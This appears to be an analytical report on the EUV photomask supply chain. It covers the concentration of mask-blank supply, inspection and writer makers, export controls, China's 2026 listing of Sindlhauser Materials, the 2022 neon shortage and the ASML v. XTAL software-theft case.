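QYResearch's market-research report *EUV Mask Blanks* gives the most precise figure for AGC and HOYA's combined share, 93.7 per cent of revenue in 2024, but it is a weak source. Its estimate of the total market, $259 million, looks too low. AGC said in 2023 that it was aiming for blank sales of more than ¥40 billion by 2025 (about $300 million at the exchange rate of the time), and HOYA is about to spend a similar sum on one new plant.

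The companies' own publications support the general picture but don't establish exact market shares. HOYA's *Review of Operations*, part of its 2026 annual report, claims an "exceptionally high market share" and calls HOYA the primary supplier for the most advanced EUV processes. AGC (2020) aimed for half the world market by 2025 but seems to have fallen far short. According to *消息称豪雅空白 EUV 掩膜产能有限，影响三星电子芯片扩产*, on the Chinese site IT之家, the Korean trade publication THE ELEC reported in November that HOYA's share was above 70 per cent and that Samsung, which used to buy eight blanks from HOYA for every two from AGC, now relies on HOYA even more.

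It is therefore reasonable to estimate that HOYA supplies somewhat over 70 per cent of blanks and AGC most of the rest. The claim that only two companies supply blanks in volume is better supported than any of the percentages.

This concentration is already causing supply problems. Samsung expects to use 5,500 EUV blanks this year, and THE ELEC reports expected growth of 25 per cent a year over the next three years, which would bring the figure to about 10,700. For comparison, a 2018 industry survey counted 2,185 EUV masks for the whole year. 东方财富网's *空白掩膜版供需矛盾凸显* (2026), also citing Korean media, reports that Samsung asked HOYA for more blanks for next year, but HOYA could not fully agree because other chipmakers also wanted more. HOYA's new plant in Singapore, with an initial investment of about ¥42 billion, will not open until the financial year starting in April 2028.

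Samsung is in the final stage of evaluating EUV mask blanks from the Korean company S&S Tech. If the blanks pass, S&S Tech will become the world's third supplier, though probably a small one at first.

A third supplier has taken surprisingly long to emerge, given how profitable the business is. HOYA's information technology division, which makes blanks and glass for hard disks, had an operating margin of 52.5 per cent last year, according to HOYA's *A 10-Minute Synopsis of the Integrated Report 2026* (2026). HOYA (2026) tells investors that it looks for small markets in which customers have extreme requirements and find it hard to switch, and that it develops blanks so closely with chipmakers that a second supplier can barely get a foothold. This is a sales pitch, but it fits the record. Applied Materials, one of the world's largest makers of chip equipment, was developing EUV blanks in 2018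 but was still not among the volume suppliers six years later. Chipmakers have to test a new blank for a long time before they trust it, and there are too few customers to support many producers.

If blank deliveries stopped, fabs could keep making existing products, because a finished mask can go on printing for a long time. The shortage would first affect new chip designs and replacements for worn or damaged masks. That would be a serious problem for AI processors, because companies such as Nvidia introduce new designs almost every year.

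### Writing the pattern

The mask shop coats the blank with a resist and draws the pattern with electrons. A multi-beam writer has an array of 512 by 512 beams, about 262,000 in all, and switches each one on and off as the array sweeps over the blank. Unlike an older single-beam writer, it takes about the same time to write any pattern.

If the writer builds the pattern from spots 20 nanometres wide, the patterned area of a full mask, 104 by 132 millimetres, contains about 34 trillion spots. With 262,000 beams, each beam writes about 130 million of them. Pattern-correction software also increasingly produces curved shapes, which a single-beam writer can only approximate with many small rectangles.

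Lines can also end up slightly out of position, because charge left in the plate by earlier electrons bends the beams that arrive later. The size of the error depends on how dense the pattern is in that area. *EUV mask technologies* describes a correction, tested with the mask writer's manufacturer, that predicts the error and moves the beams to compensate.

The eBeam Initiative (2022), an industry forum, said that multi-beam machines wrote practically all EUV masks used in production. Two companies sell them: IMS Nanofabrication in Vienna, which introduced the first in 2015, and NuFlare in Yokohama, a subsidiary of Toshiba. Respondents to the forum's survey last year ranked mask writing as the top priority for investment at the leading edge in 2026 (Silicon Semiconductor, *eBeam Initiative Survey predicts continued growth in photomask market*).

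Intel owns most of IMS, so its competitors depend on an Intel subsidiary for their mask writers. In 2023 Intel agreed to sell about 20 per cent of IMS to the investment firm Bain Capital, at a valuation of $4.3 billion. Intel (2023) then announced that it would sell about another 10 per cent to TSMC. The stake does not give TSMC control, but it makes TSMC an insider at a supplier it could hardly do without. HOYA, which makes mask blanks, tried to take over the mask-writer maker NuFlare in 2019. The deal would have put blanks and writers under one owner, but Toshiba bought out NuFlare's other shareholders instead.

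### Inspection and repair

After writing the pattern, the shop develops the resist, etches the absorber and searches the mask for errors. Inspection in EUV light best shows what a scanner will print. DUV light hardly enters the mirror, so it can miss a buried bump, and it blurs the smallest features. Electrons show those features sharply, but they also reveal little beneath the surface.

In 2019, Lasertec, of Yokohama, launched the first machine that inspects patterned masks with EUV light (Lasertec, 2025). *EUV mask technologies* names no other maker of such a machine. It cites a test, done in cooperation with Lasertec, in which the machine's images were 4.7 times better than those from DUV inspection. An independent comparison would be useful, but the physics also suggests that EUV light should produce better images.

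Lasertec's *Business Report* (2026) describes a new mask inspection machine that works three times as fast as the first model. Fabs use it to check masks on arrival and at intervals afterwards, because masks get dirty in use. Lasertec also makes machines that inspect blanks, so a long stoppage at Lasertec would affect blank makers, mask shops and fabs alike. Its orders rose from ¥105 billion to ¥238 billion in the financial year to June.

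KLA, of California, is Lasertec's main competitor. It has improved the software that finds defects in DUV images and developed an inspection machine with several electron beams, which Samsung helped test. Losing Lasertec's machine would hurt chipmakers badly, but they could work without it. Samsung started making chips with EUV in 2018, a year before the machine existed. A fab can instead print test wafers and inspect those, though this is slow and uses scanner time.

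When inspection finds a defect in the absorber, the shop can usually repair it. Zeiss makes a repair machine that directs an electron beam at the flaw in the presence of a gas, and the choice of gas determines whether the beam removes or adds material. Zeiss also makes the microscope that most shops use to judge whether a defect matters. It illuminates the mask the way the scanner does and shows the image that would reach the resist. No one else sells an EUV version. Chipmakers therefore depend on Zeiss both for the optics in their scanners and for checking their masks, though a fire at a plant serving one business need not affect the other.

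### The pellicle

In DUV lithography, a thin transparent film called a pellicle sits a few millimetres in front of the mask. Dust that lands on it is out of focus and doesn't print. Pellicles are much harder to make for EUV because nearly every material absorbs EUV light. An EUV pellicle is only tens of nanometres thick, has to span an area larger than a playing card without support, and gets very hot during exposure.

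The light also has to pass through it twice, once on the way to the mask and once on the way back. If the film lets through 90 per cent each time, the share that remains is

0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

With a pellicle over the mask, the fab loses almost a fifth of its light and therefore a good part of its speed. A pellicle that tears can also contaminate the scanner and stop it for some time. Some fabs have therefore used EUV masks without a pellicle and checked them more often. This is easier to justify for memory chips or small processors than for a large processor that fills the exposure field.

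ASML developed the first commercial EUV pellicles and licensed the technology to Mitsui Chemicals, which makes them in Japan. TSMC has developed its own.

### Japan's place in the chain

| Step | Main suppliers | Country |
|---|---|---|
| Low-expansion glass | AGC; Corning | Japan; United States |
| Mask blanks | HOYA; AGC | Japan; HOYA also in Singapore |
| Multi-beam writers | IMS; NuFlare | Austria; Japan |
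| Inspection with EUV light | Lasertec | Japan |
| Other inspection | KLA | United States |
| Repair and checking of repairs | Zeiss | Germany |
| Pellicles | Mitsui Chemicals; TSMC for its own use | Japan; Taiwan |
| Protective carrying cases | Entegris; Gudeng | United States; Taiwan |

Japan holds more of this supply chain than the United States, Europe or Taiwan. It has nearly all the production know-how for blanks, makes the only inspection machine that uses EUV light, and has a main supplier at three of the other six steps.

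*EUV mask technologies* counts 31 suppliers, an average of 2.4 per step. The average doesn't show that Zeiss and Lasertec are each the only supplier in one speciality. It also gives every supplier equal weight, so S&S Tech would count as much as HOYA once it shipped its first production blank.

The mask supply chain will soon have to change to handle larger masks. The newest EUV scanners shrink the mask's image by a factor of four in one direction and eight in the other, so a standard mask fills only half the usual field. To print a large processor, the fab has to join two exposures. This cuts the scanner's speed from 175 wafers an hour to about 125, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC, Samsung, and Intel shore up support with ASML*. In September, ASML, TSMC, Samsung and Intel backed a switch to masks twice as long, measuring 6 by 12 inches. The industry has used the present size since the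 1990s and kept it when it moved to EUV.

TSMC plans to have a pilot line for the larger masks by 2031 and full readiness by 2033 (Huang, 2026, *TSMC, ASML's 2031 photomask target puts High NA EUV suppliers*). Blank makers will have to coat a plate of twice the area without more defects, and the makers of mask writers and inspection machines will have to redesign their equipment. The present suppliers seem likely to keep their places, because only they have customers willing to pay for the development, though a newcomer could use the change to enter the market.

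### The mask shops

The number of mask companies fell from about 60 in 1985 to 30 in 1995 and fewer than 15 in 2004, according to *EUV mask technologies*. Equipment became more expensive with every generation, and low mask prices drove out the smaller shops. At the same time, the big chipmakers brought mask-making back in-house. Captive shops, which belong to a chipmaker, had 35 per cent of the market in 2008 and 65 per cent in 2020.

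The best figures on market share come from the trade association SEMI, which collects them from the mask makers. For the end of 2022 it put the whole market at $5.5 billion and the shares as follows:

| Mask maker | Share of revenue |
|---|---|
| All captive shops | 63% |
| Toppan, now Tekscend | 13% |
| Photronics | 11% |
| DNP | 6% |
| Taiwan Mask | 2% |
| HOYA | 1% |

These figures are four years old. SEMI sells the current edition of its *Photomask Market Characterization Report* (2026) to non-members for $2,500. The figures also cover masks of all kinds, and the captive share is almost certainly higher for EUV. In a survey of ten mask shops for the year to June 2020, masks for 7 nm and finer processes made up less than 2 per cent of about 559,000 masks. The survey did not include TSMC, the biggest user of EUV.

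Only eight mask shops in the world make EUV masks. TSMC makes its own in Taiwan, Samsung in South Korea, and Intel in Oregon and California. As of July 2026, Intel was expanding the Californian site for EUV (Shilov, 2026, *Intel expands production of photomasks in California*). TSMC makes its masks and runs most of its fabs on the same island, so a war or blockade would cut off both. TSMC's fab in Arizona also relies on masks from Taiwan, as far as is publicly known.

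Merchant shops, which sell to anyone, mostly make DUV masks. The three largest have plants close to their customers:

| Merchant | Headquarters | Plants for chip masks |
|---|---|---|
| Tekscend | Japan | Japan, United States, Germany, France, Taiwan, South Korea, China |
| Photronics | United States | United States, United Kingdom, Germany, Taiwan, South Korea, China |
| DNP | Japan | Japan, Italy; joint ventures with Photronics in Taiwan and China |

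This part of the business is less fragile than the supply of blanks. If one plant closed, a chipmaker could order many of its DUV masks elsewhere after some weeks or months of testing. The merchants also matter to advanced production, because most layers of an EUV-made chip still need DUV masks.

Merchant mask shops are playing a growing role. Wang (2026), in *AI boom drives photomask outsourcing despite IP fears, Tekscend says*, reports that memory makers were long reluctant to outsource sensitive masks because they feared for their intellectual property. Demand for AI chips has filled their own mask shops, so they are giving more of the conventional masks to merchants and keeping the most advanced EUV masks in-house. Tekscend gains from this trend, so it has reason to advertise it, but the division of labour makes sense.

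### What a mask gives away

A complete set of masks shows where every transistor on a chip lies and how the wires connect them. An engineer with the set can reconstruct the circuit. The files used to write the masks contain the same information and are much easier to copy than glass plates, so a mask shop's security depends largely on its computer security.

The value of stolen mask data depends on the chip. Anyone can buy a commercial processor, and specialised firms grind such chips down and photograph them layer by layer. Stolen mask data would save a thief much of that effort and, more importantly, could reveal the design a year before the chip goes on sale. For a military chip that nobody can buy, the mask shop may be one of the few places where a spy can get the design.

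The files can also reveal how the chipmaker's process behaves, because they contain the corrected pattern, which a competitor can compare with the intended one. This knowledge is valuable in itself, as the theft of ASML's correction software in the XTAL case showed. To print the chip, however, a thief would need both the masks and a fab whose process closely matched the original one.

### Could a mask shop change the chip?

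A mask shop's staff, or an intruder in its computers, could also alter the design to put a hidden weakness or back door in every chip made from the mask.

Researchers have shown that very small changes to a chip can compromise its security. In 2013 Georg Becker and colleagues took a design based on Intel's random number generator and changed only the doping of some transistors, meaning the impurities that determine how they conduct, while leaving the wiring the same. The altered generator passed its built-in tests but produced numbers that an attacker could guess, which would break any encryption that relied on them. In 2016 a team at the University of Michigan had a processor manufactured with a hidden circuit about as small as a single logic cell. A rare sequence of commands charged the circuit, which then gave the attacker full control.

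These experiments show that the attack is possible, but they don't show that a mask shop could easily carry it out. The attacker would need to understand the design well enough to know which transistors to change. Adding a circuit normally means changing several masks consistently. The attacker would also have to alter the data file before inspection, because the inspection machine compares the finished mask with it. A chipmaker that checks the mask again on arrival, against its own copy of the data, would probably catch the change. Changing the doping is harder to spot on a finished chip, although another group later made such changes visible with an electron microscope.

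The company that designed the chip is less able to check the masks than the chipmaker is. Nvidia, for example, never handles the masks for its chips. Even if it did, it could not simply compare them with its layout, because the corrections have changed almost every shape.

There is no publicly confirmed case of anyone maliciously altering a mask. The best-known allegation of hardware tampering, a 2018 Bloomberg report about Supermicro servers, concerned tiny parts added to circuit boards, and the companies involved denied it. The lack of known cases is weak evidence that none has occurred, because a successful change would be very hard to find and governments might keep a discovery secret. Still, a spy who wants access to a computer can usually get it more cheaply through software. For most companies, theft of mask data is a more likely problem than tampering, which is mainly a worry for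 military and intelligence users.

The United States deals with this by accrediting suppliers. The Defense Microelectronics Activity, a Pentagon agency, approves companies for separate steps in making defence chips, including mask-making. Broadly, an approved shop has to screen its staff, restrict who can see the data, and track each mask from writing to delivery.

The approach certifies how a company works but does not prove that a particular mask is clean. It also covers only accredited plants, which mostly serve older processes, while the most advanced chips come from Taiwan. The Pentagon has therefore also paid for ways to verify chips from plants it doesn't control, and for secure production at Intel, which can make both the masks and the chips in the United States.

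### Export controls on masks

A country that built its own EUV scanner would still need masks for it, so export controls on the mask chain are a second barrier behind the controls on scanners. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of some 40 countries that coordinate export controls, has for many years listed machines that can write advanced masks. US rules also list EUV blanks and masks. Japan has required licences to export machines that inspect EUV masks and blanks since July 2023, and Dutch rules have covered EUV pellicles and the equipment for making them since September 2023.

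Japan's rules matter most here, because a buyer refused by HOYA, AGC and Lasertec could not get comparable products elsewhere. The United States could block sales of KLA's machines on its own, but not the supply of blanks.

In September the European Commission added equipment for developing and inspecting EUV masks to the EU's list of dual-use goods, which are civilian products with possible military uses. According to The Brussels Times, the listing takes effect on publication in the EU's Official Journal, after the Council and the European Parliament have had two months to examine it. The earliest possible date is therefore November. The wording probably covers Zeiss's mask microscope. A common list stops exporters from avoiding one member state's rules by shipping from another.

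The rules are much looser for DUV masks, and China has its own mask shops for them. HOYA reports that its sales of DUV blanks grew last year, partly because of higher demand from China. Multipatterning in Chinese fabs adds to that demand, since every extra mask needs a blank.

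## A small supplier cut off: Sindlhauser Materials in 2026

China can also use export controls against the firms that make lithography equipment, because it refines most of the world's rare earths. On 24 July 2026 its Ministry of Commerce barred exports of dual-use goods to 14 European organisations, including Sindlhauser Materials, a little-known company in Kempten, southern Bavaria. In October Bloomberg reported that the company was part of ASML's supply chain and might have to close within months.

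### What the company makes

Sindlhauser sells materials for coating surfaces in a vacuum. Its entry in the Key to Bavaria company directory, *Sindlhauser Materials GmbH*, lists 12 employees and a founding year of 1995. One of its main products is the sputter target, a plate of coating material. Inside a vacuum chamber, gas ions strike the target and knock out atoms, which settle on the workpiece as a thin film. The company also makes cathodes from lanthanum hexaboride, a ceramic that contains the rare earth lanthanum and releases electrons readily when hot. Its European Materials Research Society profile, also titled *Sindlhauser Materials GmbH*, lists optics, sensors, photonics and semiconductors as the fields the company serves.

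Nobody has said publicly which of Sindlhauser's materials or parts end up with ASML, as Xataka's *Un proveedor crítico de ASML puede quedarse sin materias primas chinas* points out. A scanner contains a great many coated parts, so they can't be identified from Sindlhauser's product range. The company may not sell to ASML directly. Its directory entry, which is undated and may be incomplete, lists Austria, China, France, Italy and Switzerland as target markets, but not the Netherlands. "Part of ASML's supply chain" could easily mean that Sindlhauser sells to a firm that sells to ASML.

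### How the listing works

The dispute began on 23 July, when the EU adopted its 21st package of sanctions against Russia over the war in Ukraine. The package restricted trade with 14 companies from mainland China and Hong Kong. The next day, MOFCOM added the 14 European organisations to its export-control list. *China hits Europe’s defence industry in response to the EU’s 21st sanctions* (2026), from the Warsaw think tank OSW, calls the speed and intensity of this response unprecedented. China had answered earlier packages with much narrower measures, such as those against two Lithuanian banks. In April it had put seven other European entities on the same list, but over arms sales to Taiwan, according to Daily Asian Age's *China adds 7 EU entities to export control list* (2026).

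The legal text, MOFCOM's *商务部公告2026年第30号 公布将14家欧盟实体列入出口管制管控名单* (2026), bars Chinese exporters from supplying the 14 listed EU entities with dual-use items and orders them to stop any deliveries already under way. If an export is truly necessary in special circumstances, the exporter can apply to the ministry for permission. CISTEC's *中国当局が EU 企業（計 14 社）を「輸出規制管理リスト」に追加掲載* (2026), a briefing from a Japanese export-control advice centre, traces these powers to Articles 28 and 29 of China's regulations on dual-use exports.

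The announcement also forbids anyone outside China to pass on dual-use items of Chinese origin to Sindlhauser. A German metals dealer with Chinese yttrium in its warehouse may therefore not sell it to the company, and ASML could not buy the metal and hand it over. MOFCOM has little power to punish a dealer in Germany directly, but a dealer who ignores the ban risks losing its own Chinese supplies. A month earlier, according to CMS's *China expands reporting regime for export control and adds 14 EU entities*, the ministry had also strengthened its system for reporting violations of the controls on strategic minerals, which makes a secret sale riskier.

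Sindlhauser can still buy ordinary Chinese goods. The listing hurt because China counts rare earths as dual-use items and controls 91 per cent of their processing (S&P Global, *China bans rare earth exports to 14 European companies*, 2026). Many countries have rare-earth ores, but most lack plants to separate the metals, which are so chemically alike that separation takes many steps. A company that loses its Chinese supplier therefore has few other suppliers to turn to, and those already have customers.

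The same ban did much less harm to Rheinmetall, the German arms maker, which was also on the list. Rheinmetall told S&P Global that its stocks and alternative sources would limit its exposure and that it expected no significant effect on its operations. The statement is plausible, though a listed company has reason to reassure its investors. OSW notes that since 2025 China has refused licences for rare earths when the final recipient is a defence company, so Rheinmetall had at least a year to prepare for a near-total cut-off. It also had far more money to do so than a firm of 12 people.

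Sindlhauser seems to have prepared very little. In its text for a 2024 trade fair, MedtecLIVE's *Market & Industry*, it told customers to "Rely on our supply chains!" and promised that its international partners would keep materials available. Bloomberg's sources said the company got almost all its rare earths from China.

### The search for a way out

Bloomberg's report of 14 October relies mostly on people who asked not to be named. According to Guancha's *欧盟找上中方* (2026), a detailed Chinese account, the company first reacted with panic in July, and for weeks it was unclear whether it could continue. The German and Bavarian governments stepped in to help it look for other suppliers, recycle material it already had and find funding.

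Recycling is practical because a flat sputter target wears away fastest along a ring-shaped groove, and users normally replace it when more than half the material is left. Sindlhauser already offered recycling before the listing. But material that has gone into a coating cannot be recovered, so recycling can only stretch the supply.

New sources take time for another reason. Defence24's *Chinese sanctions and their impact on European supply chains* explains that a customer who changes the source of a specialised material may have to test it, approve it again and adjust its process. With coatings, one reason for testing is that small impurities in a target end up in the film.

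Meanwhile, officials in Brussels raised the case with China. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, met Commerce Minister Wang Wentao in Beijing on 8 and 9 October. According to Bloomberg's sources, they discussed an exchange in which the EU would lift its restrictions on one Chinese company and China would then lift its own on Sindlhauser. The two sides also agreed to share more information and to warn each other of export restrictions in advance. An EU official confirmed to Bloomberg only that talks had begun on removing some entities from both sides' lists, and said every member state would have to consent to any removal by the EU.

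UDN's *歐盟中國制裁企業「一換一」* (2026) reports that Hong Kong's *South China Morning Post* identified the Chinese company as Yusha Group, a textile firm from Hubei province that the EU had listed in February 2025. Defence24 reports that the EU accused the group of supplying sensitive technology to Russian buyers.

On 26 November the EU took Yusha off its list. Xinhua's *China welcomes EU's removal of Chinese firm from sanctions list* (2026) quotes a MOFCOM spokesperson as saying that China had recently received written applications from EU companies to be removed from its own list and was reviewing them. The spokesperson did not name the companies or say when China would decide. As far as is publicly known, Sindlhauser was still on the list on 6 December. The order of events closely fits the reported exchange, but neither side has confirmed that the two removals are linked.

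Some officials disliked the deal from the start because they feared that other listed companies would ask for the same treatment, and that European firms would feel less pressure to find suppliers outside China. The EU also had to drop a measure it had justified by the war in Ukraine. I think the first worry is the most serious, because China will have got a company off a sanctions list by restricting a firm with a dozen employees, and could try the same again.

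### Stated and inferred motives

China's commerce ministry said it listed the companies in response to the EU's "egregious acts" of the day before, and also cited national security and non-proliferation (MOFCOM, 2026). It did not explain why it chose those particular companies, and it did not mention ASML.

Officials who dealt with the case suggested to Bloomberg that China chose Sindlhauser because of ASML. They believe China has spent the past year and a half collecting information on global supply chains, which allowed it to identify a small Bavarian firm as an ASML supplier. A likely source of this information is China's licensing system for rare earths, which requires foreign buyers to name their customers, explain how they use the material, and send photographs of the final product. The German government had no comparable information about its own companies.

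This makes it credible that China knew of the link, but doesn't show that China listed Sindlhauser because of it. OSW, too, thinks the 14 names were chosen deliberately, but to target Europe's defence industry. The list includes makers of drones, lasers and military trucks, so a supplier of coatings for optics and sensors would fit even without any connection to chips. Sindlhauser's place in the lithography chain may have been the reason for the listing, an additional reason or a coincidence.

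The effect on ASML is just as uncertain. Defence24 warns that the cut-off could delay scanners, but no public report identifies a delayed delivery, and ASML announced a record quarter in October. ASML is not on the list, so another coatings firm could still import Chinese material under licence and try to make the same product. Stocks can also delay a shortage. When China announced wider rare-earth controls in 2025, ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, said that the company and its supply chain held enough material for the "next couple of months", according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML is prepared for China's rare-earth export controls*. The Sindlhauser dispute has already lasted more than four months.

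### The neon shortage of 2022

Four years earlier, the chip industry lost a much larger share of its supply of another material, neon, and suffered less harm than many had feared. The lasers in DUV scanners run on a gas mixture that is more than 95 per cent neon. In a 193-nanometre laser, argon and fluorine produce the light, and the neon helps transfer energy to them from the electrical discharge. Impurities build up as the laser runs, so fabs have to keep replacing the gas. EUV light sources don't need neon.

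Air contains about 18 parts of neon per million, so a producer must process about 55,000 cubic metres of air to get one cubic metre of neon. Neon is profitable to extract only as a by-product of very large oxygen plants, which typically supply steelworks. The Soviet Union built many of these plants, and two Ukrainian companies, Ingas in Mariupol and Cryoin in Odesa, built businesses purifying the crude neon. Both stopped production when Russia invaded in February 2022. Reuters calculated that they had supplied 45 to 54 per cent of the world's chip-grade neon.

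Neon prices rose many times over, but no major chipmaker is known to have stopped a production line for lack of it. Prices had also jumped in 2014, after Russia annexed Crimea, and many companies had responded by building up stocks, finding other suppliers or cutting the amount of gas their lasers used. ASML said it got less than 20 per cent of its neon from the region. The South Korean memory maker SK hynix worked with a local gas company and the steelmaker POSCO, and by October 2022 it was buying 40 per cent of its neon at home. Chinese producers also sold more neon. The industry was also lucky that demand for chips fell in the second half of the year.

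Neon was replaceable because it is the same everywhere once it is pure enough, and because other steelworks could collect it. A sputter target made to one customer's specification is harder to replace, even though the market for it is tiny. The war stopped two neon producers, but nobody tried to prevent chipmakers from buying neon elsewhere, whereas the ban on passing Chinese goods to Sindlhauser exists to prevent the company from buying them elsewhere. Part of the answer to the neon shortage was also to buy more from China, which doesn't help when China is the one restricting supply.

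### Accidents and chosen targets

A hypothetical example gives a sense of how small risks add up. Suppose a machine has ten single-source parts, and each has a 2 per cent chance every year of a long outage, independently of the others. The chance that all ten get through the year is 0.98^10, or about 82 per cent, so the chance that at least one fails is

1 − 0.98^10 ≈ 0.18, or 18 per cent.

Over ten years, the chance of losing at least one supplier is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87 per cent. The 2 per cent figure is invented, and real parts would differ, but the calculation shows why a company with many reliable suppliers should still expect to lose one now and then.

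The calculation assumes that outages are independent. This is reasonable for accidents like the Berlin fire, but a single decision can stop several parts at once if they all need Chinese rare earths. MOFCOM's announcement cut off 14 organisations in a day. In the extreme case, where one decision stops all ten parts or none, the yearly chance of any outage falls to 2 per cent, but the manufacturer loses all ten parts at once.

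An adversary can also choose which part to cut off. Suppose the manufacturer keeps a large reserve of nine of the ten parts. Accidents then threaten production only through the tenth, so the yearly risk drops from 18 per cent to 2. But an adversary that knows which part has no reserve will choose that one, and the other nine reserves give no protection. It can also wait until stocks are low or a negotiation is under way. This is why the details that buyers hand over in their licence applications are valuable. A manufacturer planning for deliberate cut-offs therefore has to look at its weakest supplier, however small, instead of the average one.

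However, each cut-off loses the adversary's exporters a customer and encourages other buyers to look elsewhere, as the 2014 scare did with neon. A government that wants concessions also has a reason to end the restriction once it gets them. The outage may then be shorter than one of the same size caused by a fire or other accident, but the other side will have had to make concessions to end it.

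## ASML v. XTAL: software taken from a California subsidiary, and what the courts could do about it

A company or country that fears losing its supplier can try to build the product itself, and stolen files may save it years of work. In 2015, engineers leaving an ASML subsidiary in Silicon Valley took source code for its computational lithography software to a start-up called XTAL. ASML sued and won $845 million, which XTAL could not pay. The judgment did not bind a related company in Beijing, Dongfang Jingyuan Electron, which has since applied to list its shares in Shanghai.

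The subsidiary, Brion, developed the software before ASML bought the company in 2007, according to the Dutch trade publication Bits&Chips. ASML (2019) said this business brought in less than 1 per cent of its annual revenue. Fabs need the software more than that figure suggests, because scanners can't print fine patterns correctly without it. But Synopsys and Siemens sell competing programs, so chipmakers depend on Brion much less than on ASML's scanners.

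### How the software corrects a mask

The software first cuts the outline of every shape in the design into short segments that it can move separately. It then calculates how much light will reach each point on the wafer. The optics blur the mask pattern, and because light strikes the mask from many directions at once, a single blur doesn't describe the result. The software therefore adds up several:

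light at a point ≈ w1 × (blur 1 of the mask)² + w2 × (blur 2 of the mask)² + …

The wavelength, numerical aperture and illumination determine the blurs, and the weights w1, w2 and so on give each blur's share. The squares are there because brightness grows with the square of a light wave's height.

A second model predicts how the photoresist responds. In the simplest version, the resist dissolves wherever the light exceeds a threshold. In real resist, the chemicals spread a little before the fab develops it, so engineers have to tune the model's constants to measurements from test wafers.

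The software now compares each predicted edge with the design and moves the mask edge the other way. One round is rarely enough. Suppose the end of a line prints 12 nanometres short, and each nanometre added to the mask (measured at the scale of the wafer) lengthens the printed line by only 0.6. If the software moves the edge by the full remaining error each time, 40 per cent of the error is left after every round:

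12 → 4.8 → 1.9 → 0.8 → 0.3 nanometres.

These numbers are invented, but real programs also work in rounds, partly because moving one edge changes the light on its neighbours.

ASML describes the stolen code as part of its "Process Window Enhancement" business. The process window is the range of focus and light dose within which a pattern still prints acceptably. No scanner holds focus or dose perfectly steady, so the software's corrections also have to work when both are slightly off.

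A program like this is far easier to copy than one of Zeiss's mirrors. Brion's code had about 2 million lines, or 80 megabytes at 40 characters a line, which fits on a memory stick. The copy is identical to the original and runs on ordinary computers, and using it takes far less tacit knowledge than making a mirror. The thief must refit the models for each fab, because their constants depend on the resist and scanners used there. But the code contains the methods for doing this, so the thief doesn't have to repeat the developers' failed attempts.

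### From Brion to XTAL

Most of the public detail comes from the trial transcripts, which Bloomberg used for a 2022 investigation. CSET, the Georgetown research centre, republished the investigation. Zongchang Yu, an engineer educated in China, left ASML in 2012. Yu incorporated XTAL near San Jose airport in January 2014 and founded Dongfang in a government-funded business park in Beijing a month later. ASML's lawyers told the court that the two were essentially one company.

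According to ASML, XTAL's investors came from South Korea and China and included an existing South Korean customer of ASML, to which XTAL hoped to sell its software. ASML did not name the customer, but trial testimony described a $27 million contract that XTAL won from Samsung in January 2016. A chipmaker that buys its scanners from ASML has an obvious interest in a second source for the software, though Samsung's reasons are not public. Samsung pointed to ASML's statement that Samsung had no part in any malicious actions. The Dutch ownership-research firm Datenna found that the steel producer China Oriental held more than half of Dongfang until 2019.

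Yu recruited engineers from the Brion group that wrote the correction software. They told their managers they would be working on something else. Song Lan, a director of engineering, resigned in August 2015 and became a vice-president at XTAL. ASML then examined Lan's old computer and concluded that Lan had been working for both companies at once and had copied ASML files to a hard drive. Lan testified that the source code was in an email attachment, which Lan had copied by accident along with personal messages and never opened. After ASML warned XTAL that it would sue, Lan ran a wiping program that erased up to 61 gigabytes from the drive.

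Wanyu Li, who became XTAL's IT director, took all 2 million lines of code. ASML's forensic experts testified that Li uploaded part of the code to a server where about 30 engineers from XTAL and Dongfang could access it. Li later broke the drive's circuit board into pieces before giving the drive to XTAL's lawyers on the eve of the trial.

XTAL's lawyer admitted that Li had stolen the code but said nobody else at XTAL knew and that the company never used it. Yu's emails make that hard to believe. According to the experts, Yu was on messages in which staff discussed using ASML's code to speed up their own work, and sent them confidential ASML manuals. In one email Yu called ASML material a "very good reference for our modeling work". Prosecutors later brought separate criminal charges against Yu, Li and Lan.

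### The verdict, the judgment and the bankruptcy

On 28 November 2018 a jury in Santa Clara County found for ASML on all five of its claims. Bartko (2019), the law firm that represented ASML, lists them as theft of trade secrets, inducing employees to break their contracts, helping them breach their duty of loyalty, and several violations of California's computer fraud law. The jury awarded ASML $223 million (Grimes 2018, *California Jury Awards More Than $220 Million in Trade Secret Theft Case*) and $1.2 million for the cost of investigating the theft.

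Most of the award was for research and development costs that XTAL had saved. ASML could claim very little for its own losses because it still had its software and the Samsung deal collapsed before ASML lost any business. The award was more than twice the $100 million that ASML said it had spent on the technology over ten years. One possible reason is that the calculation estimated what XTAL would have had to spend, which may differ from what Brion spent.

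The final judgment, entered on 3 May 2019, was for $845,114,000. The jury had found that XTAL acted maliciously, which entitled ASML to punitive damages and, on some claims, its lawyers' fees. These probably explain most of the increase, though ASML didn't break down the total in its announcement.

According to Bartko, the judgment in *ASML US, Inc. v. XTAL, Inc.*, number 16-CV-295051, was entered against the company, XTAL, Inc. Some press accounts describe it as a judgment against an engineer, probably because they confuse it with the criminal case, in which the defendants were individuals.

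XTAL filed for bankruptcy after the verdict, before the trial court could enter judgment. In the United States, a bankruptcy filing automatically halts most lawsuits against the debtor, so ASML had to ask permission to finish its suit against XTAL. The 24 January calendar of the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Northern District of California (2019) lists both that request and XTAL's request to wind up or abandon its Chinese subsidiary.

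Three weeks later, the U.S. Bankruptcy Court was considering a more important request from XTAL, to auction its patents and software free of other parties' claims. A buyer could then have owned a program that, according to ASML's evidence, contained ASML's secrets. ASML objected, and so did the U.S. Trustee, the government official who supervises bankruptcies.

The bankruptcy court sided with ASML and sent the case back to the trial court. ASML (2019) announced in May that it could not collect the $845 million, but that a settlement would give it most, if not all, of XTAL's intellectual property. The settlement kept the software from going to another buyer, but it could not remove copies from the computers of engineers in Beijing.

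### State theft or private enrichment

On 11 April 2019 the Dutch newspaper Het Financieele Dagblad reported that Chinese spies had stolen from ASML. It said the thieves were senior researchers with indirect ties to China's science ministry and had taken source code, price strategies and secret user manuals (DutchNews.nl, *Chinese spies steal secrets from Dutch chip maker ASML*, 2019). The newspaper called the theft the largest known espionage case at a Dutch company and wrote that XTAL received Chinese state aid (NL Times' *Chinese spies stole trade secrets from Dutch chip maker ASML* has a longer summary).

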